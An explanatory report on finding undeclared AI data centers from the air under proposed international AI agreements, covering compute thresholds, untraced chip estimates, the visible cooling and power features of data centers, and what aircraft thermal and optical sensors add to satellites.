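# Finding Hidden AI Data Centers from the Air, and the Airspace Access It Requires

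## What hidden compute is and why an agreement would have to look for it

Hidden compute is AI hardware that a party to an international agreement must declare and open to monitoring but has not declared. No such agreement is in force. Researchers have drafted several, most of them in 2025, because they fear that states and companies racing to build more capable AI systems could lose control of them or give someone the means to do catastrophic harm. The drafts rely mainly on controlling hardware, because algorithms and data fit on a portable drive, whereas the chips needed to train the largest systems come from a handful of factories, cost billions of dollars and fill buildings.

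A party that wanted to cheat would have to house its chips somewhere, and the other parties would need a way to find the site. One proposed way is aerial surveillance, which means observation from aircraft, drones or balloons rather than satellites. It gives a closer view than satellites do, but it requires permission from the state whose airspace is used.

### Chips, data centers and thresholds

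An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once. Developers run thousands of these chips together to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit data, and use many more to serve the finished model to users. A data center is the building that houses the chips and supplies them with electricity, network links and cooling. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes that heat is the main thing an observer overhead can hope to see.

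AI chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These speeds come from specification sheets, and performance on real workloads can differ.

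An agreement also has to specify how much computing matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Drafters can state it as a total number of operations for one training run, or as a rate of operations per second for a facility. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues bans training outright at 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of that peak would complete in 29 days. Anthony Aguirre's proposal sets its ban at 10^27, which would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months at the same rate per chip.

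The limits on facilities vary just as much. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a license for any facility above 10^17 operations a second, or roughly 100 H100s, and ban those above 10^19, or roughly 10,000. Scher and colleagues would monitor anything with at least 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. Depending on which proposal the parties adopt, a search could therefore have to find anything from a large data center campus to a pair of servers in a small room.

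### What counts as hidden

Most AI data centers are undisclosed but not hidden, since a site is hidden only if the government leaves it out of its declaration under an agreement. Companies don't have to publish the addresses of their data centers, and Epoch AI's catalog of large sites covers only about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information on Chinese computing is opaque. But the local utility and the government may already know about a site that is missing from a public catalog, and the government could declare it on the first day of an agreement.

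Lying about the work done at a declared site is a separate offense from hiding a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the undeclared use of declared clusters from the existence of undeclared clusters. A cluster is a set of chips that one party controls and can use together. Catching undeclared use takes instruments inside the building, since the roof and the chillers look much the same whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Extra chips in an unlisted room of a known data center fall between the two cases. Baker and colleagues count them as an undeclared cluster, but an aircraft is little help in finding them either.

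At any moment, some chips have been delivered but are not yet in a working data center. *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch AI counts chips when vendors deliver them, and that installation can take weeks or months longer. An undeclared stockpile of these chips is technically hidden compute, because it breaches the duty to declare. But it draws no power and gives off no heat, so aerial sensors can detect almost nothing until someone plugs the chips in.

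### Why the search is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks:

- **Preventing escape from control:** inspectors make sure that chips in monitored facilities do not break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** authorities make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** somebody finds the chips that already existed when the agreement began and that nobody declared.

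Methods for monitoring chips include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning declared workloads to see whether the results match. New chips are trackable because few firms can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the required lithography machines. As a crude fallback, inspectors can cut the power to a facility if monitoring leaves doubts, and governments can halt chip production if tracking fails.

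The search has no such fallback, since nobody can switch off a data center that hasn't been found. It also gets harder as the threshold falls. Smaller facilities have fewer features that set them apart from ordinary buildings, there are more ordinary buildings of their size, and fewer people work there who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody disguises them, and that detection gets much worse below that. Monitoring declared chips costs more when there are more sites to cover, but it still works. They therefore conclude that detection fails before monitoring does.

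They expect thresholds to fall for two reasons. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given dangerous capability, so an agreement must lower its limit to keep covering that capability. Better hardware, along with training methods that need less communication between chips, lets the same computing fit into smaller or scattered sites. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that no fixed limit is likely to remain adequate indefinitely, and that verification may serve mainly to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses.

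Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheater will cheat where detection is least likely, so a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites, but the search would find only 30 percent of hidden sites. The regime would then catch about 30 percent of violations, and spending more on cameras at declared sites would not raise that rate.

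Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme assumes that control of new chips works, and the amount of searching depends on that assumption. If it holds, detection is needed only once, at the start, because no more chips can leak into hidden sites. If chips do leak, the search has to continue indefinitely. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and sovereignty obstacles, which they say may constrain the search before the technical limits do. That is a large omission for a method that needs access to airspace.

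### The untraced chips

Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper bound of about a million chips on the largest cluster that could be hidden today. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have an identified corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this 4.5 million could also be traced with more work, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They base that reduction on judgment and give no calculation for it.

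The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, and China's at just over 5 percent. Both figures are consistent with a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center in June 2025 held about 300,000, so a million in one place would have been more than three times as many.

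An untraced chip is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI calculates "other" by subtracting its estimates for the big owners from its estimate of total sales. It bases those estimates on company disclosures, analysts' reports and capital spending, and nobody has tracked the chips by serial number. Epoch AI explains that the remainder includes government-backed projects, private firms, national laboratories and dozens of smaller cloud companies, the largest of which, CoreWeave, runs 850 megawatts of data centers. The size of the remainder is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated "other" by around a million H100-equivalents. That error was as large as the whole amount that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

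The bound could also be too low, because Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are. A government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to an undeclared site, and those chips would still count as traced. Public research identifies the owner of 78 percent of the stock but the building for only 15 percent. The million is a reasonable guess at what nobody can assign to an owner, but a determined state could hide more.

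Chips have been smuggled outside official channels in bulk. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips are not necessarily hidden compute, because Beijing could still declare them under a future agreement even though their owners concealed them from American export authorities. But they are among the easiest chips for a state to leave out of a declaration, because no seller's records show them in China.

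Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone totaled 2 million H100-equivalents. If the untraced share stays constant, the untraced amount grows in proportion to total capacity. A customs-based estimate from October 2026 places about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 in China, twice the share in the ownership data. The two datasets use different methods and cover different periods, so the gap between them is not a count of missing chips, but it indicates how far good public estimates can diverge.

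### Where aircraft fit among the search methods

Arms control has long classified monitoring by whether it needs the observed state's consent. A state can use national technical means, chiefly satellites, on its own and without the other's consent. Cooperative monitoring, such as posting inspectors at a gate, requires the observed state's agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification and recorded which methods each includes. The right-hand column below adds what each method requires of the state being searched.

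| Method | Proposals that include it (of 8) | What it needs from the state under search |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Nothing |
| Challenge inspections (ground visits to a suspected site on demand) | 6 | Entry to the site |
| Aerial surveillance | 5 | Access to airspace |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 | Utilities' cooperation, unless spies obtain the records |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 | No consent, though the state can try to cut off contact |
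| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 | Consent for interviews, none for spying |

The survey credits five of eight proposals with including aerial surveillance, but it counts any mention, and some are slight. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) refers to "satellite imagery and other forms of aerial observation" in an entry on remote sensing that otherwise covers satellites and infrared imaging in general. The paper classifies the whole entry as national technical means, which it defines as methods that need no approval from individual nations. That is right for satellites, but an aircraft over another state's territory needs that state's approval or has to fly covertly. By the paper's own definitions, overflight therefore belongs with inspections under access-dependent methods. The misclassification makes aerial surveillance look like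 something a worried state could start doing without another state's approval.

Baker and colleagues rate satellite and aerial imaging lower. They describe six layers of verification, each of which they think could eventually verify compliance by itself: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They separately list satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary mechanisms that are either too narrow to complete any part of the job or plainly open to circumvention. They think images help most in combination with inspections. This is cueing, which means using one source of information to choose the sites to examine with another.

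Their confidence in the stronger layers rests partly on the number of people who could report a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and any of them might have reported one. This is less reassuring for a small site with a small, loyal crew, where Koopmanschap and Barten also expect fewer human sources. Records tracking each chip from the factory would help at sites of any size, but they are hard to reconstruct for the millions of chips sold before anyone kept them. Overhead images could matter most for those older chips. Even images that find nothing could help, because hiding from satellites may require involving more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data center underwater to avoid being seen. It may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees could talk.

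## What an unconcealed data center shows from above

Nearly all of a data center's electricity ends up as heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store no energy. At an undisguised site, the cooling machinery and the equipment that brings in power are mostly in the open. How much of this equipment an observer can recognize depends mainly on the site's power use.

### From chips to heat

Published estimates of the power needed per chip seem to disagree. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt (kW) each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW for 100,000, or 1.5 kW each.

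The figures differ because they include different equipment. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, adds up the load in steps. Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 700 watts. It rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, because the server also contains ordinary processors, memory, fans and power converters. Servers running real jobs use about 80 percent of that rating, or about 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds another 30 to 110 percent; Parshall uses 60 percent and gets 1.6 kW at the electricity meter. Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 kW matches a working server without its cooling, while Teague and colleagues include the network switches that connect a large cluster.

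Parshall's allowance for cooling suits a small installation with ordinary air conditioning. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data center catalog, assumes that a site's total power capacity is only 1.2 times that of its computing equipment for Google or Amazon, and 1.4 times for other operators. But Epoch AI starts from the equipment's full power rating rather than its typical use, and adds 14 percent for networking and other equipment. For H100s, those factors give 1.7 to 2.0 kW per chip. That range is better for interpreting a photograph, because engineers size a cooling plant for the heaviest load on the hottest day. Counting the fans therefore gives an estimate of the site's maximum power draw, which may be well above its current draw.

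Newer chips give off less heat for the same computing. Parshall puts one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled servers at 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly half the H100's figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a catalog entry from September 2026, estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone), or 1.2 kW each. By the third quarter of 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 5 MW. If an agreement states its limit in computing capacity, observers will therefore have to find a weaker heat source every year, even if the limit never changes.

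The heat is still intense for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 10 MW facility of roughly 2,000 square meters, or 5 kW per square meter, about five times the power of midday sunlight on the same area. Parshall's larger example, 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW on at least 5,000 square meters including the cooling, comes to about 6 kW per square meter. A campus with more room spreads the heat out. The developer of a 100 MW site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced a footprint of 100,000 square meters, or 1 kW per square meter. At all of these sites, pumps and fans concentrate the heat in a limited number of machines, most of them outdoors, rather than letting it rise evenly through the roof. Analysts look for those machines.

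### The visible features

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize these features in ordinary daylight satellite photographs. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and reports that most features are recognizable at a ground resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel. The table combines the guide's descriptions with details from Epoch AI and Koopmanschap and Barten.

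| Feature | Appearance from above | Ground resolution needed | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat and often pale roof | 10 m to find a large building, 50 cm to study what surrounds it | Warehouses and factories |
| Cooling towers | Blocks topped by large circular fans, often several feet across or more | 50 cm | Cooling towers of other large buildings |
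| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes in rows, with grids of small fans on top | 50 cm for the boxes, finer than 30 cm for the fans | Chillers at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames and box-shaped transformers | 50 cm | Substations that serve other customers |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes without fans, evenly spaced along the hall | 50 cm | Shipping containers and storage units |
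| On-site gas turbines | Larger units in neat rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Any gas-fired power plant |
| Construction works | Cleared ground, then foundations, steel frame and roof | 10 m for cleared ground, finer for the rest | Any large building site |

Epoch AI tells a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because each is common on its own. A warehouse may have the same big pale roof, but it has trucks and loading bays along its edges where a data center has generators and chillers.

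In the United States, a substation usually stands in the open. In China and the United Arab Emirates, it is often inside a building, where only the cables coming out reveal it, and those may run underground. A substation next to a data center may also supply someone else. Gas turbines are easy to see, but many data centers have none because they buy their power from plants elsewhere.

Cooling equipment is the most informative feature, but it is easy to misread. A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporating water, while an air-cooled chiller refrigerates the water that circulates through the building and blows the heat into the air. Water-cooled chillers generally sit indoors, so only their towers are visible. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that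 size. The standard Amazon Web Services building is harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less viable as chips draw more power per rack, but for now a large AI site can lack obvious cooling equipment even when nobody is trying to hide it.

Analysts can learn the most from overhead images while a data center is being built. The project typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and for part of that time the building has no roof, so its interior is visible. Analysts can sometimes tell from the foundations how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold. Once the roof is on and the site is running, little changes except the cars in the parking lot. If a site was finished before an agreement began, inspectors would have to rely on archived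 images of its construction. The Federation of American Scientists notes that old images are easier for the public to obtain than new ones.

### How the picture changes with size

A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW and is hard to overlook. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 MW. Epoch AI calculates that the seven cooling towers on one building at Google's Omaha site, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, can remove about 210 MW of heat. At the same ratio, a 150 MW site needs ten such fans, each eleven pixels wide in an image with 50-centimeter pixels. Developers are planning far bigger sites. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in July 2025 Meta announced Hyperion, a data center with an expected capacity of one gigawatt on a site almost the size of Manhattan. At 1.7 to 2.0 kW per chip, one gigawatt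 would run about 500,000 to 600,000 H100s.

At 10,000 H100s and 10 MW, the site may be a single building of about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten call a bank of cooling towers next to such a building anomalous, citing a US government survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of the rest. But the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, nearly all of them in the smaller group, so roughly 175,000 of these smaller buildings have a tower, too many for a tower alone to identify a data center. The type of tower is better evidence. Engineers use tall, ground-mounted towers only above 5 to 10 MW, because they are uneconomic below that, whereas an ordinary commercial building has a small unit on its roof. An analyst therefore has to judge how large the towers are relative to the building beside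 them.

At 1,000 H100s, or about 1 MW, manufacturers' reference designs use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, each rated at a few hundred tons of refrigeration. One ton is about 3.5 kW, so one large unit or a few smaller ones would be enough. Central chillers serve 3 percent of US commercial buildings, the same share as cooling towers, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as rare. But the buildings with central chillers hold 19 percent of commercial floor space, and a plant of about a megawatt is normal for a hospital or a mid-size office block. Cooling equipment therefore stops being unusual somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW.

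A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-meter container. Vertiv sells a container of this size with two to six cooling units among the racks and the condensers mounted outside. The condensers look like those of any commercial air conditioner of the same capacity, so nothing visible from above identifies the container as a data center. Packaged air-conditioning units of this kind serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings and 58 percent of commercial floor space. Even labeled data centers are numerous at this scale. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide above 0.1 MW.

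### Finding sites in the images

The best evidence on whether images can reveal such sites comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which labels sites in satellite images as data centers or something else. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents on this result, which they acknowledge is a single analysis.

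The sample supports the conclusion about large sites better than the one about small sites. The classifier missed all four sites below 10 MW, but the largest of these was 3.2 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are invisible, because a method that found half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. And a high detection rate is only useful if false alarms are rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of America's commercial buildings, inspectors would have nearly 6,000 false alarms to check.

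For *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained a classifier to recognize data centers. Yet the Federation of American Scientists still considers automated detection mainly conceptual, because it would need many training images and a reliable way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. It also doubts that a human analyst could pick out even very large data centers without knowing where to look, since the buildings can be too generic. Money is a smaller obstacle for a state. At the lowest price the Federation quotes for commercial images, about $15 per square kilometer, one pass over a country the size of China would cost around $150 million, though sharper images can cost many times more.

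Researchers mostly use images to check a location they already have from another source. For example, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took addresses from vendors' records, then used aerial and satellite images to confirm that each point fell on a building that could plausibly be a large data center.

Epoch AI builds its catalog in much the same way, with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It treats neighboring buildings with a common chip owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. Its researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a *New York Times* report, for example. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site they had already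 identified in Indiana. Sometimes they find sites they weren't looking for. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. So an experienced analyst can spot an unlisted data center when the search area is a county or a business park and the owner builds to a familiar pattern, but an analyst looking for a government's secret facility might have neither advantage.

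As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the catalog covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported comes from an older version of the catalog. Public researchers can therefore now match roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity to specific buildings. However, most of the listed sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the total. The coverage figure is also a poor guide to what a systematic search from above would find, because Epoch AI has not tried to photograph whole countries and inspect every building.

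### Ajman and Colossus

Two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists show how much analysts can learn once they know a site's location. The first follows the Ajman site, where the developer Khazna plans 20 data halls of 5 MW each. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials, close to a power station and a housing development. Khazna announced the project on October 15, 2024 and said it had broken ground. A free European satellite image with 10-meter resolution, taken the day before, confirms this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line that turned out to be the beginning of a road.

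Khazna's later claims were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. The analyst concedes that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised in October 2024 that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it moved the first phase to December 2026.

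The May 2024 image is the most relevant one for an agreement. It shows that work had started five months before the announcement, but nothing in it identifies the future building as a data center. An inspector without a tip would have seen just another construction site on the edge of a growing city.

The second case is Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI developer xAI has about 200,000 chips. An analyst might not recognize the main hall from its large white roof alone, but the equipment around it includes cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, gas turbines, backup generators and three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of the substations. The third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it had the same capacity. An announcement from the utility confirmed the estimate, with 8 MW from the small substation,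 142 MW from the first large one and 150 MW planned for the other. The total of 300 MW is 1.5 kW per chip, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The turbines drew attention when photographs from a chartered airplane showed more of them than xAI's permits allowed.

Both sites were large and well documented before the analysis began. The analysis is good evidence that images can expose a false statement about a known site, but it didn't test whether anyone could have found the sites unaided.

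### From fans to chips

Images also give a rough measure of a site's power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating each unit's capacity to the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies. The calculation is then

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, and lies between 1 and the ratio of total power to IT power. The Google building in Omaha has 210 MW of cooling, so dividing by an overhead of 1 to 1.2 gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

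The cooling estimate for the Omaha building almost exactly matches the water flow listed in a permit for the site. In other cases where Epoch AI had an independent reference, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The range for Colossus was wider, from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

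Estimating a data center's chips from its power requires information that no photograph contains. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are all hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images still allow independent checks on visible infrastructure and construction, and broad estimates of capacity. Given Epoch AI's results, this answers the objection about power reasonably well, but the Federation concedes that photographs from above cannot show the chips inside a building.

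Epoch AI fills the gap from other sources. When it doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes the mix that the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. The assumed mix greatly affects the estimate of a site's computing capacity. At Google Omaha, the same cooling towers could serve about 160,000 H100s at full rating or some 540,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the site in 2028, since either would use 237 MW.

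In a search, the exact number of AI chips matters less than whether a site has any, and images are weak evidence of that too. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI. They think the liquid cooling that some new AI chips need might set AI sites apart, but they expect a state could hide the difference fairly easily. Finding an undeclared data center from above would give inspectors a reason to ask for entry, but they would have to look inside to establish whether it broke the agreement.

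## What aircraft add to satellites

The parties to an agreement could use aircraft for two jobs. In an aerial search, aircraft fly over a territory strip by strip to look for sites that nobody has reported. In an aerial inspection, they examine a site that is already under suspicion because of a satellite image, a utility record or an informant. Both terms come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress. The study dealt mainly with Soviet missiles and its sensor figures are 35 years old, but its mathematics of searching also applies to buildings.

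Aircraft are slow at searching but good at inspecting. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that aircraft add much to satellites at either task, because both see only a building's exterior. They conclude that facilities of the same sizes escape detection by both. They are probably right about daylight photographs, since an ordinary chiller still looks ordinary in a sharper picture. The case for aircraft is stronger when the sensor measures heat.

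### How much detail each can see

Light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens, which physicists call diffraction, so two points that lie close together blur into one. For a camera looking straight down, the smallest separation it can show is

ground resolution = 1.22 × wavelength × height ÷ lens diameter

with every length in the same unit. This is the best case. Coarse pixels, vibration and turbulent air all make it worse.

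In visible light, with a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometers, a satellite 500 km up with a 0.7 m telescope can resolve details 44 cm across. A camera with a 5 cm lens in an airplane at 3 km can resolve details about 4 cm across. The airplane's lens is 14 times narrower, but it is 167 times closer to the ground, so it shows detail about 12 times finer.

The resolution an analyst needs depends on what they want to know. The Office of Technology Assessment reprints military estimates that, for a vehicle, an analyst needs a resolution of 1.5 m to notice that something is there, 60 cm to recognize it as a vehicle, 15 cm to identify the type and 4 cm for a technical analysis. These figures are rough, since other estimates in the same study differ a good deal. Satellite images are already sharp enough to recognize a large data center, but an airplane's pictures would help to identify the machinery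 beside it and measure the fans. A picture with 4 cm resolution would probably have prevented Epoch AI's mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site, where analysts took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Aircraft can also photograph a building from the side, which Koopmanschap and Barten think resolves some of the ambiguity in satellite images of smaller facilities. Satellites can tilt their cameras too, but this increases the distance to the target and makes the image coarser. An aircraft a few kilometers away can photograph the walls, where a building without obvious fans might have its air intakes.

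Thermal images are blurrier than visible-light images taken with the same optics, whether from a satellite or an aircraft. Objects at ordinary temperatures radiate most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometers, 20 times longer than visible light, and blur grows in proportion to wavelength. The same 0.7 m satellite telescope therefore resolves only about 9 m in thermal images, while a 5 cm lens on an aircraft at 3 km resolves about 0.7 m.

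Satellite operators can recover some of this loss by using shorter waves. At 4 micrometers, in the mid-wave infrared band, a 0.7 m telescope at 500 km resolves 3.5 m. World Construction Network gives the same resolution for HotSat-1, a thermal satellite of the British company SatVu. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. Its successor, HotSat-2, has a better resolution, according to SatNow's *SatVu Releases First Light Imagery from HotSat-2 Satellite*. The airplane's advantage in thermal detail over these satellites is therefore about fivefold or a little less, not twelvefold. But an object at room temperature radiates less than a tenth as much at 4 micrometers as at 10, and by day reflected sunlight mixes with the signal.

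Finer resolution matters most for small sources of heat. Suppose an exhaust vent one meter square is 20°C warmer than the roof around it. The vent fills about one-eightieth of a 9 m image cell, so the cell looks only 0.25°C warmer than its neighbors. The difference is about 1.6°C in a 3.5 m cell and can be nearly the full 20°C in a 0.7 m cell. An airplane can therefore pick out single warm machines whose heat would be averaged with the roof's in a thermal satellite image.

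A large plant doesn't require that much detail. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. SatNow describes the image as thermal evidence that the refinery was active. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu tells investors that its images also show which substation units, cooling equipment and generators at a data center are under load. The refinery image is more concrete evidence than that claim, but refineries have much hotter equipment than data centers.

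### Night, cloud and surprise

Warm spots on a roof are easier to interpret at night, after the sun's heat has faded. The time of year could matter even more. On a January night in a cold climate, an office block's chillers run very little, while a data center's are still removing the heat of every chip inside. A thermal flight could use that difference to shorten a list of buildings that look alike in photographs. The list would still include other buildings that run around the clock, such as telephone exchanges and refrigerated buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten mention both in their discussion of electricity records, but they do not consider what a night flight might add. Such a flight would plausibly help, but this has not yet been demonstrated for small data centers.

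Satellites can image heat at night too, but at times that the observed state can work out in advance. WMO's *Satellite* (2026) lists HotSat-2 as orbiting at 512 km and crossing the equator northbound at noon local time, so it always crosses southbound around midnight. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a report to the Defense Department which estimated that a state might have to avoid being seen by satellites for only 20 minutes a day in total. A data center's building would stay visible during those minutes, but its operator could reduce the heat it gives off by pausing a training run and letting the cooling equipment wind down. An airplane could arrive at another time, such as four in the morning, and circle until the operator had to restart the machines.

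The airplane's advantage of surprise is shrinking. According to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*, SatVu plans ten satellites that could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. An operator could not pause work for every pass without losing much of its working time. Surprise also depends on how much notice the observers must give, and a flight announced two days ahead is more predictable than a satellite.

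Cloud blocks both visible light and heat radiation. An aircraft can fly beneath it, but its sensor covers a narrower strip from lower altitude. In 1991, aircraft were also useful for carrying radar, which works at night and through cloud. Radar satellites can now image sites in those conditions at resolutions finer than a meter, according to SPIE's *Satellite warriors*. But radar shows shapes and surfaces, not temperatures. Under persistent overcast, a satellite can still map a suspected site, but measuring its heat requires an aircraft below the cloud.

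### Instruments that need to be close

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and can record the height and shape of equipment precisely. The Office of Technology Assessment rates its resolution as high but notes that bad weather and foliage block it. An analyst with accurate dimensions could estimate how much machinery a hall might hold. Ordinary overlapping photographs can provide similar measurements, so lidar is helpful but not essential.

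Air samplers and microphones work only inside the atmosphere, so no satellite can replace them. An air sampler could detect exhaust from a data center's turbines or generators, which can emit large amounts. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, argues in *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) that the turbines at xAI's Memphis site were probably the city's largest industrial source of smog-forming nitrogen oxides. But every gas-fired power plant emits the same gases, and a data center that buys its electricity from the grid emits mostly warm air.

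Detection by sound has a closer precedent. American planners once worried that the noise of the cooling fans on the Peacekeeper, a mobile nuclear missile, would reveal its position. A data center has far more fans, but so does a factory, and a microphone has to be near the site to distinguish fan noise from traffic noise.

Magnetic sensors have the shortest range. They detect the disturbance that a large steel object causes in the Earth's magnetic field, which weakens with the cube of the distance. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the range for finding a submarine at about 900 m. Transformers contain plenty of steel, but the magnetic background in a town would hide their signal. All these instruments could add detail about an isolated site that inspectors already suspect, but they would be little help in finding one.

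### Airplanes, drones and balloons

The table compares the vehicles that could carry such sensors. The entries for aircraft follow the Office of Technology Assessment's survey.

| Platform | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Covers whole countries repeatedly, without consent | Coarser heat images, predictable passes |
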